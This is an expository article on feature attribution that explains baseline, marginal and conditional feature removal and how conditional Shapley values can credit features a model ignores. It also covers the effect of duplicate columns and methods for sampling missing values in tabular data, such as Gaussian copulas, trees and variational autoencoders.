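# Replacing removed features with plausible values: generative infilling and surrogate models in feature attribution

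## Why removed features are replaced with plausible values

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, its attribution, for how much it contributed to that output. The features may be columns of a table, patches of an image, words in a sentence or stretches of a time series. If a hospital model predicted that a patient had a 70 percent risk of readmission, feature attribution would divide the difference between that risk and the average patient's risk among age, diagnosis, blood pressure and other features.

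Many of the methods that produce such numbers remove part of the input and measure how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 existing methods that simulate removing features, including most of the widely used ones. They described each method by how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures (usually the prediction, sometimes the error), and how it summarises the measurements. Removing a feature is harder than it sounds, because most models have no way to mark a feature as unknown.

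### Models that cannot take a hole

A trained model is a function $f$ with a fixed list of arguments. If it learned from twenty columns, its output is undefined for nineteen values. Filling the gap with zero does not remove the feature, because the model processes zero like any other value, even where it would be an extreme measurement, such as a blood pressure of zero. Images raise the same difficulty. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that a convolutional network cannot ignore a missing region, because it slides small filters across an unbroken grid of pixels. If a patch is blacked out, the network processes the black pixels as part of the image.

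Some models can make predictions without a value for every feature. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process each as a separate token, so one can remove a patch by dropping its token. Ensembles of decision trees can learn which branch a missing value should follow, as *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) describes for hospital records. But what a tree learns depends on why the values were missing. For one measurement in those records, most of the gaps belonged to patients with low glucose, so a missing value suggested that the patient had low glucose. One could also train a separate model for every subset of features, but $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets, and the predictions would then come from models other than the one that needs explaining.

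Removing a feature usually means choosing what to put in its place. Let $x$ be the input and $N$ the set of its $n$ features. A coalition $S$ is the set of features that stay in the input, with values $x_S$; the others, $\bar S$, are removed. The value function $v(S)$ is the output assigned to the input when only $x_S$ is known. Covert and colleagues also require that $v(S)$ not depend on the original values of the removed features, a condition that some methods fail. Blurring part of a photograph, for example, violates it because a large shape such as a mountain remains visible through the blur.

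### Baseline, marginal and conditional removal

Baseline replacement sets the removed features to fixed values $b$, such as zero, grey or a padding token:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}).$$

Marginal removal fills the gap with values from other data points $X'$, drawn without regard to the features that stayed, and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\right].$$

Conditional removal averages only over values that could occur together with the known ones:

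$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

A medical table might have a row for a pregnant 29-year-old woman. If we remove her sex and keep the other features, a zero baseline turns her into a pregnant man when the table codes men as 0. Marginal removal draws the sex of another patient, so it produces a pregnant man about half the time. Conditional removal always produces a woman, because every pregnant patient in the data is a woman. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) uses the example of a pregnant man to criticize permutation importance, which shuffles one column across the rows of a dataset and measures how much accuracy falls. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism using retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

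*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows an image of a handwritten digit in which some pixels are kept and the rest come from other digits picked at random. The result is a scatter of stroke fragments that nobody would write. Such splices lie off the data manifold, the region of input space where real data are found. Frye and colleagues argue that if a small number $d$ of hidden factors generate all $n$ features with little noise, then real data satisfy $n-d$ constraints linking the features, and a splice will generally violate them.

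The three formulas give the same answer under certain assumptions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the popular method SHAP, starts from the conditional expectation and simplifies it in two steps. If the features are independent of one another, conditional removal reduces to marginal removal. If the model is also linear, the average output equals the output at the average input, so a baseline of feature means gives the same answer. Marginal removal became the default in SHAP's software. But real features are seldom independent, and people mostly use these explanations because their model is not linear.

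### What models do with implausible inputs

Training constrains a model's output only where there were training data. Elsewhere the output is whatever the fitted function gives, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, calls "extrapolation, not interpretation". This is the main reason for replacing removed features with plausible values, and several experiments suggest that the problem occurs in practice.

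Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a linear rule with ten features, so the correct order of importance was known. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all recovered that order. When they gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the forests and neural networks ranked both above three other features with the same coefficient, and frequently above a feature whose coefficient was 20 percent larger. Linear regression still gave the correct order, so the error required both a flexible model and correlated features.

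A smaller simulation shows the mechanism. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ was correlated with $x_1$, so the data lay in a band along the diagonal of a square. Shuffling $x_2$ scattered the test points over the whole square. In the two corners without data, each tree predicts from a leaf that extends into one or the other of the dense corners. The forest's predictions therefore vary with $x_2$ there, although the true outcome does not depend on it.

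Frye and colleagues tested explanations of single predictions on 10,000 generated points, each with twenty features that were noisy readings of one hidden binary value. In one percent of the points, the outliers, the first five features took the opposite value. An outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to the five deviant features. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional removal failed far less often. Marginal removal can splice a normal point with another point of the opposite hidden value, which creates an outlier that the detector then flags. The comparison somewhat favors conditional removal, because the experimenters had written the data distribution themselves and could sample from it exactly,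 which nobody can do with real data.

Fixed blanks in images have caused similar trouble. Jain and colleagues blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in photographs and passed them to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on the pattern of black squares. Over many images, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze and carton, and once a quarter of the picture was gone, they were mostly unrelated to what remained. A vision transformer with the same patches dropped as tokens kept its original prediction much longer, and any change was to a related class. Retraining the ResNet on images with missing patches also reduced the problem, which suggests that the cause was unfamiliar input more than lost information.

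These networks are from an older generation, but *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) repeats the contrast for ResNet-50 and treats token dropping as a reason to prefer transformers for this kind of work. Explanations of the ResNet depended heavily on the fill colour. When Jain and colleagues computed attributions with eight different colours in 2022, the sets of most important patches agreed across colours barely more than random sets would.

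### Two routes to the conditional value

The conditional expectation avoids such inputs by definition, but it can be hard to compute. In a table with a handful of yes-or-no columns, one can average the model's outputs over all rows that match $x_S$, as Frye and colleagues did with ten binary features. This doesn't work when no other row matches, which can happen with continuous columns and always happens with images.

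One route is to model the missing part. An infiller, any model that supplies values for the removed features given the kept ones, draws $M$ completions from an estimated distribution $\hat p$, and the explainer averages the outputs:

$$v(S) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f\left(x_S, x^{(m)}_{\bar S}\right), \qquad x^{(m)}_{\bar S} \sim \hat p(\,\cdot \mid x_S).$$

For tabular data, $\hat p$ can be as simple as a multivariate normal distribution. For images, it is usually a generative network, and some methods use a single completion instead of an average.

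The other route trains a surrogate, a second model that takes partial inputs and learns to output the average directly, without replacement values. A single call to the surrogate then gives $v(S)$ for any coalition. Frye and colleagues developed both routes and reported that the surrogate was more accurate and stable but less flexible, while the generative route produces imputed values that a sceptic can inspect.

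*RelShap* (2026) describes a compromise that fills in removed features without conditioning on the kept ones, but accepts only completed inputs that a classifier places near the real data. Its explanations may then depend on how good the classifier is. The same caution applies to every method in this family, since each adds a model whose validity must be checked. According to *ExplainerPFN* (2026), conditional methods inherit the errors of the density estimator.

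### From removal to scores

A value function assigns a number to each of $2^n$ coalitions, which is far too much for anyone to read. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, catalogue the ways of condensing it. The cheapest is the leave-one-out score, which removes one feature and keeps all the others:

$$a_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

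Leave-one-out attribution needs only one removal per feature, but it gives odd scores when features overlap. Suppose a model has just two inputs, the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Under conditional removal, taking out either one doesn't change the prediction, because the other determines its value, so both score zero.

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages a feature's effect over all orders in which the features could be added:

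$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v\big(B_\pi(i) \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(B_\pi(i)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all $n!$ orders of the features, and $B_\pi(i)$ is the coalition of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. If the model's output is 0.5 with neither temperature known and 0.9 with one or both, each temperature adds 0.4 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each receives 0.2. The scores always sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, which is 0.4 in this example. An exact calculation needs every coalition, but practical methods sample them. Most coalitions lack many features, so the choice of replacement values matters more than in a leave-one-out score, where the rest of the input is intact.

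*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which switches off random parts of the input and runs the model on each altered copy. In images, it does this by greying out patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses its coefficients as the attributions.

A further family of methods searches for a mask. The optimizer looks for a small set of features whose removal pulls the output down,

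$$S^* = \arg\min_{S}\; v(N \setminus S) + \lambda |S|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of a larger set, or else for a small set that keeps the output high on its own. Such a search will settle on whatever mask moves the output most cheaply, and that may include masks that work only because the filled image looks strange.

Researchers often compare explanations using the deletion test, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed in *RISE* along with the insertion test. The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, most important first, and plots the predicted probability of the class against the fraction removed. A steep fall, and so a small area under the curve, counts as evidence for the explanation. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, and a steep rise is better. Both tests use baseline replacement themselves, because they have to fill in the missing pixels.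 Petsiuk and colleagues knew that the filling could mislead the classifier, since an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas may look like a balloon. They therefore inserted pixels into a blurred copy of the image. For deletion they kept constant values, because a good classifier could often reconstruct small blurred regions.

### Faithful to what?

The forest's response to an irrelevant feature in the empty corners of its square is part of how the function behaves. An engineer who wants to know what the function computes, perhaps because it will one day receive strange inputs, may want an explanation to include that response. Such an explanation has fidelity to the model, meaning that it reflects how the function reacts to its inputs, including unusual ones. A doctor who wants to know what can be learned about the prediction from a patient's test results has little use for impossible patients.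 The doctor needs an explanation with fidelity to the data, which reflects what can be learned about the output from each feature on realistic inputs. Conditional removal favors fidelity to the data so strongly that it can credit a feature the model never uses.

*ExplainerPFN* still treats the choice as an unresolved tension, and user ratings do not settle it either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods, analysts rated a variant that draws every removed feature independently as the clearest, although independent draws make impossible combinations even more common. The argument for plausible replacements is good, but it assumes that the infiller or surrogate gets the conditional distribution roughly right. It is an empirical question how much fidelity to the data these methods deliver when that distribution is only estimated, and how much fidelity to the model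 they give up in exchange.

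## How conditional removal credits features the model never uses

Even if an infiller draws every missing value from its true distribution given the rest of the input, an explanation based on it can credit a feature that the model ignores. This follows from the definition of conditional removal and can happen with only two binary features.

### One feature used, one ignored

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let them agree in 90 percent of cases. The model $f(x) = x_1$ ignores $x_2$. Its output is 1 for the input $(1,1)$ and 0.5 on average, so the two attributions must add up to the difference, 0.5.

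With only $x_1$ known, the output is certainly 1. With only $x_2$ known, the infiller has to supply $x_1$, and 90 percent of its draws are 1. The conditional values are

$$v(\varnothing) = 0.5, \quad v(\{1\}) = 1, \quad v(\{2\}) = 0.9, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 1.$$

There are two orders in which to add the features. If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the value by 0.5 and $x_2$ adds nothing. If $x_2$ comes first, it raises the value by 0.4 and leaves only 0.1 for $x_1$. The Shapley values are the averages:

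$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 0.4) = 0.2.$$

The ignored feature gets two fifths of the credit because it helps to predict the feature the model uses. Marginal removal draws $x_1$ independently of $x_2$, so $v(\{2\})$ falls to 0.5 while the other three values of $v$ stay the same. The Shapley values then become 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

The credit can also be negative. For the input $(1,0)$ the model still outputs 1, but given only $x_2 = 0$, $x_1$ is probably 0, so $v(\{2\}) = 0.1$. The Shapley values are then 0.7 for $x_1$ and $-0.2$ for $x_2$. Changing $x_2$, which has no effect on the output, has more than doubled the attribution of $x_1$, which determines the output.

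*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through the case where the two features always agree. Each feature then receives 0.25, and the explanation doesn't show which one the model uses. Conditional removal only runs the model on inputs that can occur. On those inputs, a model that outputs $x_1$, a model that outputs $x_2$ and a model that outputs their average are the same function, so they must get the same explanation. When the features agree 90 percent of the time, the models differ on the other 10 percent of cases, and the gap between the two attributions is 0.1.

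An ignored feature has more chances to gain this kind of credit when the model uses more features. It can gain credit in any order that adds it before at least one of the features the model uses. If the model uses nine features, this happens in nine-tenths of the orders. The amount of credit it gains in each depends on how well it predicts the features that are still missing.

### Linear models with correlated features

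The same calculation works for continuous data. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be jointly normal and standardized, with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$, and let $f(x) = b x_1$. Given $x_2$ alone, the expected value of $x_1$ is $r x_2$. The conditional values are therefore $v(\varnothing) = 0$, $v(\{2\}) = b r x_2$, and $v(\{1\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = b x_1$, which gives

$$\phi_1 = b x_1 - \frac{b r x_2}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{b r x_2}{2}.$$

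Marginal removal would give the used feature $b x_1$ and the ignored feature 0. Conditional removal moves $b r x_2 / 2$ from the used feature to the ignored one, and this amount grows with the correlation. The ignored feature can even receive all the credit. For example, when $b = 1$, $r = 0.8$ and the input is $(0.8, 2)$, which is not an unusual point for such data, the output is 0.8. The ignored feature receives 0.8 and the used feature receives 0.

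*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) derives a way to compute conditional Shapley values for any linear model with normally distributed features. One of its test models is $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, explained at the point $(1,1,1)$. With independent features, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3. Correlation between $x_2$ and $x_3$ moves their attributions closer together. At a correlation of 0.8 they are 2.4 and 2.6, although the model still gives $x_3$ 50 percent more weight than $x_2$.

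They also tried this on records of 25,535 people from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model but included it among the features to be explained. Marginal removal gave it no credit, while conditional removal gave it noticeable credit and reduced the relative importance of the other features. The exact amounts depend on the assumption that the survey data are normally distributed, but the formula above predicts such credit wherever an omitted feature is correlated with one in the model.

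*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reports a similar result that is harder to interpret. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a sparse linear model on 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Conditional removal gave credit to the other seven as well. But they estimated the conditional expectation by averaging over matching rows, and a precise measurement may match only one patient. Knowing that measurement then fixes the prediction, so any feature can look fully informative. Some of the credit probably came from having so few matching rows, a problem a perfect infiller would not have.

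Some methods described as conditional don't credit features the model never uses. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for ensembles of decision trees, can estimate conditional expectations from the share of training examples that reached each leaf. But the trees hold no information about features they never split on, so TreeSHAP cannot credit them, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

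### Why the dummy axiom still holds

People often justify Shapley values by a theorem: they are the only way of dividing $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ among the features that satisfies a short list of axioms. One of these, the dummy axiom, seems to rule out credit for an ignored feature. In its original form it states that

$$\text{if } v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S) \text{ for every } S \text{ without } i, \text{ then } \phi_i = 0.$$

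The condition applies to the game $v$, not the model $f$. In the two-feature example, $v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing) = 0.4$, so $x_2$ is not a dummy in the game, and the axiom allows it credit. Janzing and colleagues explain this by treating the game as a second function, whose inputs are switches for whether each feature is known. That function depends on the switch for $x_2$, even though $f$ does not depend on $x_2$.

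Sundararajan and Najmi state a stronger axiom about the model. If changing feature $i$ never changes $f$, whatever the other features are, then feature $i$ should get zero attribution. Baseline and marginal removal satisfy this axiom because replacing the value of an ignored feature doesn't change the output of $f$. Conditional removal violates it. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) calls the requirement on the game Pointwise Null and the requirement on the model Functional Null.

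The uniqueness theorem takes $v$ as given, so it does not determine how to remove features, and Shapley values satisfy the original axioms under every removal method. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the theorem gives little support to conditional removal, since the axioms are natural requirements for a model but have no obvious meaning for a game that mixes the model with the data. Others accept that unused features receive credit, which they see as reflecting a different kind of dependence. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which mainly uses conditional removal, describes it as dependence on the information in a feature, as opposed to algebraic dependence. Whether a feature should get credit for its information depends on the purpose of the explanation.

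The axiom also does not hold in reverse. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) stress in *Null importance* that a feature with a Shapley value of zero may still contribute, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. At the point $(0.8, 2)$ in the linear example, $x_1$ adds 0.8 when it comes first and subtracts 0.8 when it comes second.

### Leave-one-out scores under the same removal

The credit for ignored features comes from combining conditional removal with the Shapley average. A leave-one-out score with the same conditional values behaves quite differently. For the ignored feature in the binary example, it is

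$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

If a model ignores a feature, removing only that feature while all the others are known gives it an attribution of zero, because the output is the same for every value the infiller could supply.

Conditional removal also underrates the feature that the model does use. When $x_1$ is removed, the infiller can usually restore it from $x_2$, so its score is only $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, compared with 0.5 under marginal removal. The table shows how both features' scores under conditional removal change with the strength of their relationship, for the input $(1,1)$.

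| How often $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree | Shapley, used $x_1$ | Shapley, ignored $x_2$ | Leave-one-out, used $x_1$ | Leave-one-out, ignored $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent (independent) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90 percent | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Always | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The low score for $x_1$ is an instance of a general rule. Write $x_{-i}$ for all features except $i$. The conditional leave-one-out score is

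$$a_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_{-i}, X_i) \mid X_{-i} = x_{-i}\right].$$

Suppose feature $i$ takes discrete values and the rest of the input predicts its actual value with probability $q$. A fraction $q$ of the replacements then restore the original input and contribute no difference. If the output is a probability, the remaining replacements can change it by at most 1, and so

$$|a_i| \le 1 - q.$$

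If a word is 95 percent certain given the rest of its sentence, it cannot score more than 0.05, even when the classifier uses only that word.

For a linear model, $a_i$ equals the coefficient $b_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and its expected value given the other features. It measures how surprising the value is, weighted by how much the model responds to it. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) study the corresponding score for a whole dataset, which is the average squared change when one feature is dropped. In a linear model, this score is the squared coefficient times the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. With two standardized normal features it is $b^2(1 - r^2)$, so a correlation of 0.9 lowers the score by 81 percent. They call this reduction "correlation distortion" and warn that users may read a score of zero as proof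 that the outcome does not depend on the feature.

Verdinelli and Wasserman disagree with statisticians who had recommended Shapley values as a remedy on the grounds that identical features get equal, positive credit. If the outcome depends on only one of $d$ identical features, that feature's Shapley value is its squared coefficient divided by $d$, which is close to zero when $d$ is large. If the outcome depends on every feature except one that is identical to the others, the unused feature can receive a large value. Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer a leave-one-out score divided by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In a linear model this equals the squared coefficient, but for exact copies it is zero divided by zero. They also define a score that treats the feature as independent of the rest, but note that it requires predictions where there are few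 data, as marginal removal does.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses a chain of causes to show how Shapley values and leave-one-out scores differ. In the chain, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise, $X_3$ is $X_2$ plus noise, and the outcome is $X_3$ plus noise, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ add no information about the outcome once $X_3$ is known. When the value of a coalition is the variance it explains, the Shapley values are 2/6 for $X_1$, 5/6 for $X_2$ and 11/6 for $X_3$, because they reflect how useful each feature is on average when others may be missing. The leave-one-out scores, which measure what each feature adds when all the others are present, are 0, 0 and 1.

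Zheng and Raskutti propose replacing the Shapley average with a feature's smallest contribution in any order. In the chain, this gives the two redundant features a score of zero and $X_3$ a positive score. The rule is sensible for discarding redundant features one at a time, but two exact copies would both score zero, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit readings did under leave-one-out, so a user who dropped every feature with a zero score would lose the information they share.

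### Adding a duplicate column

Shapley values also depend on which columns the analyst chooses to list. Kumar and colleagues consider two features $A$ and $B$, then add a column $C$ that is an exact copy of $B$. The copy adds no information, but it changes the orders over which the Shapley value averages. $A$ used to come before $B$ in half of the orders. Now it comes before both copies in only a third of them, and its Shapley value changes from

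$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(AB) - v(B)\big]$$

to

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{2}{3}\big[v(AB) - v(B)\big].$$

In the binary example, let $A$ be the used feature $x_1$ and $B$ the ignored feature $x_2$. Listing $x_2$ twice lowers the attribution of $x_1$ from 0.3 to about 0.233. Each copy of $x_2$ receives 0.133, so the total for $x_2$ rises from 0.2 to 0.267. With nine copies of $x_2$, $x_1$ receives 0.14 of the total 0.5, although it is the only feature that affects the output. As the number of copies grows, the attribution of $x_1$ approaches 0.1, its leave-one-out score.

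If the analyst instead duplicates $x_1$ and the model still reads only the original column, the original and its copy each receive 0.183, and $x_2$ falls to 0.133. The leave-one-out score of $x_1$ drops from 0.1 to 0.

Kumar and colleagues see this as a serious problem for audits. Suppose $B$ is a sensitive attribute and $C$ is a harmless-looking column that matches it perfectly. If one auditor includes both columns and another includes only $B$, they report different amounts of influence for $B$, even though their models behave identically on all real data. The combined attribution of $B$ and $C$ also differs from the attribution of $B$ when $C$ is left out (0.267 versus 0.2).

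Marginal removal avoids this problem, because an extra column that the model ignores gets zero and leaves the other attributions unchanged. But a model retrained with the duplicate may split the weight between the copies. If the new model averages $x_1$ and its copy, its predictions on real data are the same as before, but marginal removal gives each copy 0.25 instead of 0.5 to one. The explanation then depends on how the training algorithm split the weight. Because marginal removal also produces impossible inputs, Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two kinds of removal a catch-22 and conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance.

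Chen and colleagues replied in the same year that having two answers is not a flaw, because each is meaningful in its proper application. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that ordinary linear regression has the same difficulty, since correlated columns allow very different coefficients with the same accuracy. These replies are persuasive on the choice between conditional and marginal removal, but conditional attributions still depend on the list of columns. In Chen and colleagues' own health example, adding body mass index to the list changed the conditional attributions of the model's four features, although the model stayed the same.

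One proposed remedy, asymmetric Shapley values (Frye, Feige and Rowat, 2019), averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, only one order remains in the binary example, and the attributions are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. A redundant copy that comes after its original receives nothing and does not alter the other scores. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, the attributions are 0.1 for $x_1$ and 0.4 for $x_2$, so the feature the model ignores gets most of the credit. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies the asymmetric version to gene data, where researchers may know some of the causal order, but for most tabular data nobody knows the order.

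A simpler remedy is to treat duplicates as one feature and remove them together. This restores the original attributions of 0.3 and 0.2 however many copies there are. It is less helpful for features that are only partly redundant, because there is no obvious threshold for how redundant they must be before they are grouped. Grouping $x_1$ with $x_2$ would give the pair the full 0.5 without showing which one the model uses.

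## Sampling missing values in tabular data

The examples so far used distributions simple enough to write down. With a real table, the distribution of the removed columns given the kept ones must be estimated from the rows alone. The two end points are easy to compute, since $v(\varnothing)$ is the average output and $v(N)$ is $f(x)$. In a table with $n$ columns, each of the other $2^n - 2$ coalitions needs its own conditional distribution, which makes 254 distributions for eight columns and 16,382 for fourteen.

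### When only the row itself matches

The most direct estimate averages the model's output over the rows that match $x$ on every kept feature. Sundararajan and Najmi compute it by adding the features one at a time and, at each step, deleting the rows that differ from $x$ on the new feature. If the number of matching rows grows without limit, these averages converge to the true conditional values.

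Continuous measurements break the procedure. If $x$ is in the table and each of its values is unique, the first deletion leaves only $x$ itself. For every non-empty coalition $S$ we then have

$$v(S) = f(x), \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \phi_i = \frac{f(x) - v(\varnothing)}{n}.$$

The first feature in each order gets all the credit, and each feature comes first equally often. All features therefore get the same attribution, whatever the model computes.

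Sundararajan and Najmi saw this happen with the linear diabetes model described earlier. On the original data, the attributions of body mass index varied more between patients than those of sex. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received identical attributions, even though body mass index had the largest coefficient and sex was not in the model.

Sundararajan and Najmi also tried a looser rule, which counts a row as a match if each kept value is within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the value in $x$. The two widths gave different attributions, and they had no clear way to choose between them. Matches also run out quickly as more features are kept. If the features were independent and normally distributed, and a patient had average values on all of them, the narrower width would match about 35 of the 442 patients on one feature, about three on two features,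 and usually none on three. Matches run out more slowly when features are correlated, but more than four fifths of the coalitions that can be formed from ten features contain at least four features.

### Weighting rows by similarity

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, extended Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, to features that depend on one another. One of their methods, which they call empirical, replaces matching with weights. It measures the distance $D_S$ between $x$ and each training row $x^{(i)}$ using only the kept features. The distance is a scaled Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account the spread of each column and the correlations between columns. A bell-shaped function turns distances into weights,

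$$w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{D_S(x, x^{(i)})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The method keeps the heaviest rows until they hold a chosen share of the total weight, such as 95 percent. It then joins the kept values of $x$ to the removed values of each of these rows and averages the outputs:

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f\big(x_S, x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\big)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

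A very small bandwidth puts nearly all the weight on the nearest row, which is almost as fragile as exact matching. A very large one weights all rows equally, and the method becomes marginal removal. Between these extremes, the replacement values come from rows that only resemble $x$, so some implausible combinations remain. The problem gets worse as the user keeps more features, because fewer rows are close on all of them. The user must then rely on a handful of rows or accept less similar ones. Categorical columns such as occupation also need a numerical encoding or a different distance.

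### Normal distributions and copulas

Another option is to fit one distribution to the whole table and derive all the conditional distributions from it. The multivariate normal distribution makes this easy. Its parameters are the column means $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which one can calculate directly from the training rows. For a coalition $S$, split them into kept and removed parts:

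$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix} \mu_S \\ \mu_{\bar S} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} \Sigma_{SS} & \Sigma_{S\bar S} \\ \Sigma_{\bar S S} & \Sigma_{\bar S \bar S} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Given $x_S$, the removed features are again normally distributed, with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{\bar S \mid S} = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_{\bar S \mid S} = \Sigma_{\bar S \bar S} - \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S \bar S}.$$

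Conditioning on the kept values shifts the mean of the missing values to their prediction from the kept ones, and reduces their covariance by the amount the kept values explain. For example, if two standardized features have a correlation of 0.9 and $x_2 = 2$, the draws of $x_1$ have a mean of 1.8 and a variance of $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$.

The conditional mean is a linear function of the kept values, and the conditional covariance does not depend on them, so this method goes wrong on the many real tables that have curved relationships, or measurements that vary more among large specimens than among small ones. A normal distribution also has no limits, so it can produce a negative weight or length, and it cannot represent categories.

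The Gaussian copula, which Aas and colleagues also proposed, keeps the actual distribution of each column and assumes normality only for the dependence between columns. Let $\hat F_j$ give the share of training rows with a value no larger than a given one in column $j$, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each value to the normal value at the same percentile, $z_j = \Phi^{-1}(\hat F_j(x_j))$.
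2. Draw the removed $z_j$ given the kept ones, using the two formulas above.
3. Convert each draw back to the scale of its column, $\hat x_j = \hat F_j^{-1}(\Phi(z_j))$.

Every replacement value now lies within the range of the observed data, so negative weights no longer occur. But the copula can only describe symmetric dependence, and it makes joint extremes rare. If two blood measurements tend to spike together in severe illness, it will produce too few patients with both spikes. *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (Aas, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) uses vine copulas, which can represent more kinds of dependence. It too leaves out categorical columns, because they complicate the method.

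*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) added two families with known conditional distributions. The Burr distribution suits positive, skewed data with occasional very large values, and the generalized hyperbolic distribution can model any table of continuous features. Both need numerical optimization to find their parameters, and a badly chosen family can give poor results, as the Burr distribution later did on real data.

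### Trees and autoencoders

Two other samplers learn the conditional distributions without assuming a particular shape, and both accept tables that mix numbers and categories.

The simpler method uses conditional inference trees. For each coalition, it fits a tree that predicts all the removed features jointly from the kept ones. At each step, the algorithm uses a significance test to choose which kept feature to split on, then chooses the split point. The tree stops growing when, for example, no kept feature has a significant relationship with the removed ones. To fill in $x$, the sampler follows $x_S$ down to a leaf, picks training rows from that leaf at random and copies their values for the removed features.

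Each set of replacement values comes from one real row, so the removed features are consistent with each other. They may be less consistent with the kept features, whose values can differ considerably between rows in the same leaf. If the removed features are independent of the kept ones, the tree has a single leaf and the method is the same as marginal removal, which is correct in that case. The main drawback is that the method needs a separate tree for each of the $2^n - 2$ coalitions.

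Unlike these trees, which learned to predict features from one another, the trees that TreeSHAP uses learned to predict the outcome from the features. Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's results on survey data about drug use were roughly those of marginal removal, with extra credit for the most predictive feature. They attribute the extra credit to trees' tendency to split on predictive features first. In simulations, Aas and colleagues found that TreeSHAP could be highly inaccurate when features were dependent.

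A single autoencoder can handle all coalitions. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder network maps a row to a probability distribution over a few latent variables $z$, and a decoder network maps $z$ back to a distribution over rows. To train a variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning (VAEAC), the software hides random features and adjusts the networks to assign high probability to the hidden values. The trained model can then sample the removed features of any coalition by treating them as hidden.

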